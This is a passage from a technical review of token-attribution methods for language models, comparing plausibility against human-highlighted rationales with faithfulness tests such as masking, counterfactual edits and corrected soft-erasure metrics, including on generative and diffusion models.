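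Kamp and colleagues' e-SNLI results fall between those of the other two studies. With a fixed k, LIME, Partition SHAP and Vanilla Gradient generally matched the annotators better than the other three methods in ferret, which all use signed sums. Kamp and colleagues are inconsistent about the order of the leading three. They describe the two word-hiding methods as better than the gradient methods, but then report that Vanilla Gradient agreed with people more than those two did. The word-hiding methods matched people better at small values of k, while gradient methods needed larger values. With dynamic k, the leading three lost their advantage. Together, the three studies support preferring unsigned to signed gradient scores better than they support preferring either gradients or word hiding over the other.

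### Plausible profiles from untrained networks

Attributions can match the words people highlight better than chance even when the model is untrained. Atanasova and colleagues also tested networks with random weights. For an LSTM on film reviews, the plain gradient had an average precision of 0.108 with training and 0.106 without it, compared with 0.079 for random scores. The trained LSTM was a poor classifier there, with an F1 score of 0.57. But on sentence pairs, where its F1 score was 0.79, the gradient reached 0.50 with training and 0.41 without it, compared with 0.30 for random scores, so over half of its advantage didn't depend on training. For BERT, the untrained network scored below chance.

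Part of the match may come from the kinds of words that people mark. The e-SNLI annotators mostly marked content words, so a method that ranked content words highest for any model would look fairly plausible, even though its profile would contain no information about the model.

### Training data and model size

In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary fine-tuning with prompting, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence such as "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". They varied the training data from eight examples to the full datasets of tweets and sentence pairs, and measured faithfulness by masking tokens in order of their attribution scores.

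Profiles from prompted models were significantly more plausible than those from fine-tuned models when there was little data, but there was no significant difference with plenty of data. Fine-tuned models explained with Shapley sampling, however, had more faithful profiles than prompted models at every training size. These results are compatible because a model fine-tuned on eight examples has barely learned the task. It may well rely on words that no person would mark, and a faithful profile should show them.

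The choice of attribution method was less of a problem, because Shapley sampling did better overall than attention and Integrated Gradients on both criteria. But the criteria also conflicted in a smaller test on 100 sentence pairs, which used a prompted RoBERTa model and eight training examples. In that test, attention was the most plausible of the three methods (0.53, against 0.51 and 0.50) and by far the least faithful. All three plausibility scores are close to the 0.48 that Zhou and colleagues report for random scores on e-SNLI. Atanasova and colleagues report 0.30 for the same measure and dataset, so plausibility figures from different papers may not be comparable.

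Larger models don't necessarily have more plausible profiles. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to four sizes of DeBERTaV3, from 22 to 304 million parameters, with 100 texts per dataset. One dataset, CoS-E, consists of common-sense questions with five answer choices.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | IOU with annotators |
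|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, smallest | 0.920 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| e-SNLI, largest | 0.932 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| CoS-E, smallest | 0.331 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| CoS-E, largest | 0.378 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Heyen and colleagues conclude that LIME's explanations are to some extent misaligned with the models' decision processes, because the models improved but the explanations matched the words people highlighted no better. This doesn't follow, because a larger model can become more accurate by using words that annotators left unmarked, and a faithful method would then show no gain in plausibility. On e-SNLI, accuracy also rose by only about one point, which leaves little improvement to detect.

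The rise in comprehensiveness is weak evidence that LIME became more faithful. On e-SNLI, the rise is only about one and a half times its standard error, and Edin and colleagues' work on normalisation shows that such scores aren't comparable between models. Heyen and colleagues also found lower comprehensiveness for neutral sentence pairs than for contradictions. They suggest that a neutral pair often stays neutral when words are removed, however good the explanation is.

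### A test with translations

Most of this evidence on faithfulness comes from masking or deleting words. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods in Natural Language Inference*, used translations instead. They gave multilingual models the same sentence pair in English and in four other languages, matched the words between languages, and correlated the scores of the matched words. They argue that a faithful method should give high scores to corresponding words. They found that the most plausible methods, those that agreed best with the words people highlight, were not the most faithful.

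Unsigned Gradient × Input had the highest correlation, 0.72, while the signed version had 0.06 and LIME 0.04. But the size of a layer's activations, which is calculated without using the model's output, reached 0.70. Any score that stays stable under translation seems to do well on this test, even if it doesn't explain the prediction. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between the two rankings is due to faithfulness.

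### How readers interpret highlighted words

Overlap scores are calculated without showing anyone an explanation. Tools usually display a profile by shading each word according to its score, but readers' judgments of a word's importance don't always match the shading. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that word length, sentence length and the number of explanations a person had already seen affected how important people thought a word was. The paper proposes corrections for word length and repeated exposure.

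In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) studied how the words on either side of a word affect people's interpretation of its shading. They showed 100 crowdworkers 150 shaded sentences from Wikipedia and told them that a model was deciding whether each sentence was a fact. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. The shading was random for 64 participants and came from SHAP values for the other 36. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how the neighbours' shading affected the ratings, after accounting for the word's own shading, its length and other properties.

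With random shading, the effect depended on whether the two words formed a phrase:

- **Left neighbour in the same phrase:** the ratings moved towards the neighbour's score. In "New York", strong shading on "New" would make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important.
- **Neighbour on either side, outside the phrase:** the ratings moved away from the neighbour's score, so a word seemed less important beside a strongly shaded one.
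- **Right neighbour in the same phrase:** the effect was not significant.

With SHAP values, right neighbours in the same phrase did have an effect. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP values of nearby words depend on each other. They present the study as proof that such distortions exist and not as a rule for other settings, because some of the effects with random shading were only just significant and the participants were laypeople reading English.

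Two profiles can therefore give "York" the same score and still leave readers with different impressions of its importance. Readers may interpret a method that spreads its scores over a phrase differently from one that picks a single word in it, even if an evaluator who counts phrases would treat the two as equal. Showing only the selected words, or shading whole phrases, might reduce the problem, but this would also have to be tested with readers.

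### Helping a reader and finding a shortcut

Plausibility is a reasonable criterion when an explanation is meant to help someone read a text. For example, a moderator deciding whether a long post breaks the rules wants to find the relevant passage quickly. If the moderator judges the passage personally, it matters little whether the classifier relied on it, and the words that annotators marked are a sensible guide to what the moderator needs to see. But a model trained on human rationales could also pick out such words, so an attribution method isn't obviously the best tool.

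Even for this purpose, overlap with highlighted words only approximates usefulness. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), treats utility as a separate criterion, meaning whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, for instance by making more accurate decisions. Researchers can test usefulness directly. *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English* (Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid, 2026) evaluated three techniques with users, partly through simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output.

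Plausibility is a misleading measure when the purpose is to find a model's shortcuts. In the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, a method that correctly selected only the planted token "#0" would have an IOU of 0, while one that missed it and selected "dull" could score 1. A developer who chose methods by how well they match people's highlights would favor those that make a faulty model look sound.

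Plausibility can reasonably be used as weak evidence of faithfulness when a classifier is accurate on varied texts and nobody has found a shortcut in the data, because such a model probably relies on many of the words that people would mark. In the masking test by Zhou and colleagues, human rationales did about as well as Shapley sampling, which supports this reasoning. A method that ranks punctuation first on such a model deserves suspicion. But the reasoning assumes that the model is sound, and users often want to find out whether it is.

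After choosing a method on other grounds, such as its success at finding planted tokens in a similar model, a developer can still compare its profiles with human rationales to test the classifier. If a method that reliably finds planted tokens highlights message headers where people highlight arguments, the classifier has probably learned the wrong thing.

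## Attribution for models that generate text

Most of the comparisons so far explain a single label from a small classifier. A model that writes text makes a new prediction for every token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the answer is

p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

An evaluator therefore has to decide which of these predictions to explain, and whether the tokens that the model wrote itself can receive scores.

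### Which output, and which inputs

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a profile for such a model has no fixed meaning until the researcher has stated five things:

- **Score:** the number to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability
- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed during the calculation
- **Output:** one token, a passage or the whole answer
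- **Process:** how the model generates text
- **Eligible features:** the tokens (or other parts) that can receive attribution

Suppose the prompt is "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and the model writes "Le chien est noir." Nguyen describes three settings for explaining this answer.

| Setting | Output explained | Tokens that can receive scores |
|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | Prompt and "Le chien est" |
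| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | Prompt only |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | Prompt only |

In the local setting, "Le chien est" scores highly because it helps to predict what comes next. In the prompt-conditioned setting, those words are still in the model's input but can't receive scores, and "black" scores highest.

The total attribution depends on which tokens the baseline blanks out, because of completeness. Suppose the logit of "noir" is 10 for the full input, 6 if only the prompt is blank, and 1 if everything is blank. The Integrated Gradients scores then sum to 10 − 1 = 9 over all the tokens in the local setting, but to 10 − 6 = 4 over the prompt in the prompt-conditioned setting.

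Holding the earlier output words fixed can also hide part of the prompt's influence. Once the model has written "Le chien est", it would probably continue in French even without the instruction, so the word "French" may get a low score for "noir". The span-level setting also counts the probability of "Le", which depends much more on the instruction.

Nguyen warns against the "self-attribution fallacy" of reading a local profile as if it explained the role of the prompt. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the profile for that fact puts most of the weight on the preceding words of the summary. The profile shows only what helped to predict the next token, so it doesn't rule out that a misleading sentence in the source document caused the error.

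To measure how much the setting matters, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. In the local setting, 29% of the total attribution went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt, and 36% to formatting tokens, especially the marker at the start of the text. Excluding the generated tokens from scoring also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, and nearly half of the top five tokens were different.

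Changing the score had a similar effect. Rankings for the logit and the log-probability of the same token had a correlation of 0.57, and those for the log-probability and the probability only 0.47. But Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input rank tokens identically for the log-probability and the probability. At any one point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability times the probability, which is the same for all input tokens. Integrated Gradients can rank them differently because the probability varies along its path.

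### Diffusion models and discrete choices

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of masks and fills in positions over many rounds instead of writing from left to right, so there is no next token to explain. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Nguyen lists three possible questions. The first is which prompt words led to "Paris" in the final text, and the answer is an ordinary profile over the prompt. The second is what explains the partly filled text at some intermediate round, and here the earlier states can receive scores as well. The third is which round fixed "Paris" as the answer instead of another capital. Those scores belong to rounds, not tokens, so deleting words can't test them. The evaluator has to disturb a round, run the process to the end and measure the change in the final output's probability.

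Nguyen's own experiment with a diffusion model concerns only completeness, which discrete choices inside a network can break. For example, OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the router may switch networks, which can make the output jump. Gradients don't capture jumps, so if the output rises smoothly by 1 and also jumps by 0.5, the scores add up to 1 instead of 1.5.

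On 60 questions, the median share of the change in output that the scores did not account for was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen held the router's choices fixed, this error fell steadily to 17% at 200 steps. In Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model, the order in which the text is filled in is fixed before the calculation starts, and the error generally shrank with more steps, to 13% at 2,048 for one version.

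Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients is not complete on OLMoE, so the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues don't cover it there. But missing part of the change in output doesn't make a profile more informative. The rankings still beat random orders for 91% of the explained tokens when Nguyen removed the top-ranked tokens, and for 78% when he restored them. The size of the completeness error was only weakly related to these results.

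These tests followed a rule that Nguyen proposes for all settings, which is to alter only the tokens that can receive attribution scores, keep the rest fixed, and measure the same score that the profile explains. If the profile explains a whole answer, the evaluator should recalculate the probability of the original answer rather than let the model write a new one. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this by feeding the original response back to the model token by token.

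### Fluent edits instead of deletions

Deleting words creates unfamiliar inputs for any model, but the problem may be worse for models that learned only to continue intact text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, therefore have a second language model, the editor, rewrite the important words:

1. The model under study reads a text and predicts its label as the next token.
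2. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour that label over the second most likely one.
3. The evaluator masks the top 10% of tokens.
4. The editor fills the gaps with words that should make the text fit the second label.
5. If the prediction doesn't change, the evaluator masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

Methods that need fewer tokens to reverse the prediction count as more faithful. The researchers made three editors by training open models with 1.4 to 6 billion parameters to restore texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, given the correct label.

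They first checked whether the edited texts were unusual for the model under study, Gemma-2b, meaning that the model assigned them a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on short film reviews, hardly any edited texts were unusual, regardless of how the words were replaced. For the general instruction-following version, 93% to 99% of texts with mask tokens were unusual, compared with 1% to 11% of the editors' texts. Plain deletion made 20% of texts unusual when they chose the words by gradient norm and 81% when they used KernelSHAP. A deletion test on such a model may therefore disadvantage some methods more than others.

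The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked with the smallest editor, counting 50% where the prediction never changed.

| Method | Short reviews, fine-tuned | Long reviews, fine-tuned | News, fine-tuned | Short reviews, instruction | Long reviews, instruction | News, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Erasing one token | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
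| Gradient × Input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On the fine-tuned model, the unsigned gradient did best on film reviews, as it had in the shortcut experiments on BERT. On the instruction-following model, the advantages over random selection were much smaller, and on news no method was consistently better. Integrated Gradients did about as badly as random selection on the fine-tuned model, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps along its path, so the result may reflect the approximation more than the method.

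The methods ranked similarly across editors, whereas on the instruction-following model the rankings from deletion, mask tokens and blocked attention agreed poorly. However, an editor allowed to replace only "is" in "The film is great" can fluently write "isn't" and reverse the prediction, even if "is" did nothing to make the original prediction positive. The test therefore rewards methods for finding words whose replacement could reverse the prediction, even if those words didn't produce it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit the model's shortcuts, and they tested only classification, not explanations of longer answers.

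### Keeping the same amount of text

Researchers have also adapted soft erasure to generative models. In this version, the evaluator keeps each token's whole embedding with a probability equal to the token's attribution score, and otherwise sets it to zero. The evaluator then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change across the whole vocabulary.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) identify a flaw in this procedure. The average score determines how much of the text remains, so a method with higher scores keeps more words in the sufficiency test and can look more faithful only because the model receives more text.

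Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Suppose a method gives three tokens the scores 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, with an average of 0.42. For a target of 0.6, α is ½, and the scores become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A method that originally gave 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would get the same result, as it should, because the two methods rank the tokens identically and differ only in scale. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the curve.

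Huang and Chan compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and ran a further test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows soft sufficiency, where higher is better, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on long film reviews. Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation inside the network. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients and attention.

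| Method | Tokens kept on average | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient × Input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the order is comparable. Random scores fell from second place to last, while attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom to the top. Earlier rankings from the uncorrected metric are therefore doubtful. For example, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on that metric in its comparison.

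The correction works less well for comprehensiveness. Averaged over five datasets, random scores got 0.779 on the smaller Llama, more than attention (0.768) or Value Zeroing (0.766). On the 70-billion-parameter model, random scores beat Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient × Input. As with Zhao and Aletras's original metrics, the cause could be a poor metric or poor methods.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models, but the evidence for it is weak. On the smaller Llama, its lead comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions where comprehensiveness values are unusually large. Without BoolQ, it averages 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 of attention and Value Zeroing. Huang and Chan also used its results on the same metrics to choose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model.

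### A comparison on Llama-3.1-8B

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of methods on the same Llama model in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their method, LTP, starts from the vector that the network uses to calculate the correct token's logit. It passes this vector backwards through a simplified, linear version of each layer, then scores each input token by multiplying the result by the token's embedding. DePass splits the network's internal states into contributions from each token during the forward pass, and Information Flow Routes traces the most important connections between tokens.

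The researchers removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. The table shows comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for the correct next token, in points, averaged over different numbers of tokens. Higher is better.

| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, mean | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
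| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × Input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |

LTP scores highest in every test, but averaging the attention weights came within 2.4 points of it on questions about a passage. That is surprisingly close, given how poorly attention agreed with other methods in 2019. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use deletion experiments to learn how much weight to give each attention head. Their method performs about as well as methods that need many deletions for every explanation, and it takes much less computation.

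The plain gradient, despite its success on BERT, was no better than random on two of the three datasets. Huang and Chan's results only partly support this. On film reviews, attention and Integrated Gradients also scored better than the gradient and Gradient × Input on their corrected sufficiency metric. On BoolQ, where the model answers questions about a passage, the gradient came first and attention was among the worst. The two studies used the same model, so the rankings must depend on the dataset, the test or details of the implementation.

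The test also suits LTP, whose scores estimate how much the logit would fall if a token's embedding were zero. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zero embeddings may be unlike the inputs the model was trained on. They compared LTP with a more careful intervention method and found good agreement, but they made this comparison only for attention heads, not for input tokens.

HETA did even better in its own paper's comparison, which included none of these newer methods. Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a question, then subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the relevant words. HETA scored between 4.3 and 5.1 on four models, and Integrated Gradients between −0.4 and −0.3. But a method whose attributions are never negative and add up to 1 can't score above 1 under the published formula. HETA's attributions are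 never negative, so the published figures must be on some other scale.

Large models also have knowledge from training, which a profile over the prompt can't show. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested four methods on models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that they did not distinguish answers that came from the supplied text from answers that came from the model's memory. For two of the methods, part of the failure follows from how the study converted their scores, which was to count a segment of text as a source if its share of the attribution was above average. Unless all shares are equal, at least one is above average, so at least one segment counts as a source even if the model did not use the text.

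Gradient and attention methods do not work on models available only through an interface. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to estimate which prompt sentences influenced which parts of the answer. They call the result observational because it shows which sentences tend to go together, not what would happen if one were removed.

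### Agreement, word classes and positions

No published study seems to have repeated the full comparison of agreement, word classes and positions on a large generative model. The closest recent work on agreement, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), compares 12 methods on language models, but these methods score training examples rather than the tokens of an input. Methods agreed well within a family but not across families, much as in the studies of classifiers.

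The term "attribution profile" can also be misleading in a search. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it in *ADAG* to a feature inside the network, such as a single neuron. Their profile records how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each possible output. They use these profiles to group neurons with similar roles, so their results don't show which tokens a method favours when it explains a prediction.

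In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) applied Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and SmoothGrad to models with one to seven billion parameters, to compare the words that help a model predict the next word with those that help predict a reader's brain activity. For next-word prediction, the important words were mostly at the end of the context, with a smaller peak at the beginning.

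Some of the patterns changed with the method. For Mamba-1.4B, Integrated Gradients lacked the clear peak at the beginning that the other two methods showed. For Llama3.2-1B, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input produced a series of separate peaks, but SmoothGrad did not. As in the experiments with random labels, these differences must come from the methods.

In their study of layers, Rahimi and colleagues also found that function words such as "the" and "of" mattered most when they were close to the predicted word, while nouns and verbs kept more of their influence further back. This difference disappeared in the last layer, where nearly all the importance fell on the final token, as expected, because the network computes its prediction from that position.

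Other studies of word classes give different results. In *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025), nouns made up 47% to 66% of the important words in seven short instructions, depending on the model. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that the most influential token was most often punctuation. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), interjections had the highest average scores, and prepositions and similar words had the lowest. These results needn't conflict, because counts favour common word classes and averages don't. But the studies used different texts, models and measures, and none can separate the effect of the attribution method from that of the model.

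Comparing attribution methods directly would require running several of them on one model and the same texts, as Kamp and colleagues did with DistilBERT. For a generative model, every method would also have to explain the same score and distribute it over the same tokens. Nguyen used only Integrated Gradients, yet his rankings changed considerably when he altered either choice. Two methods that differed in those settings could therefore disagree mainly because of the settings rather than their formulas.
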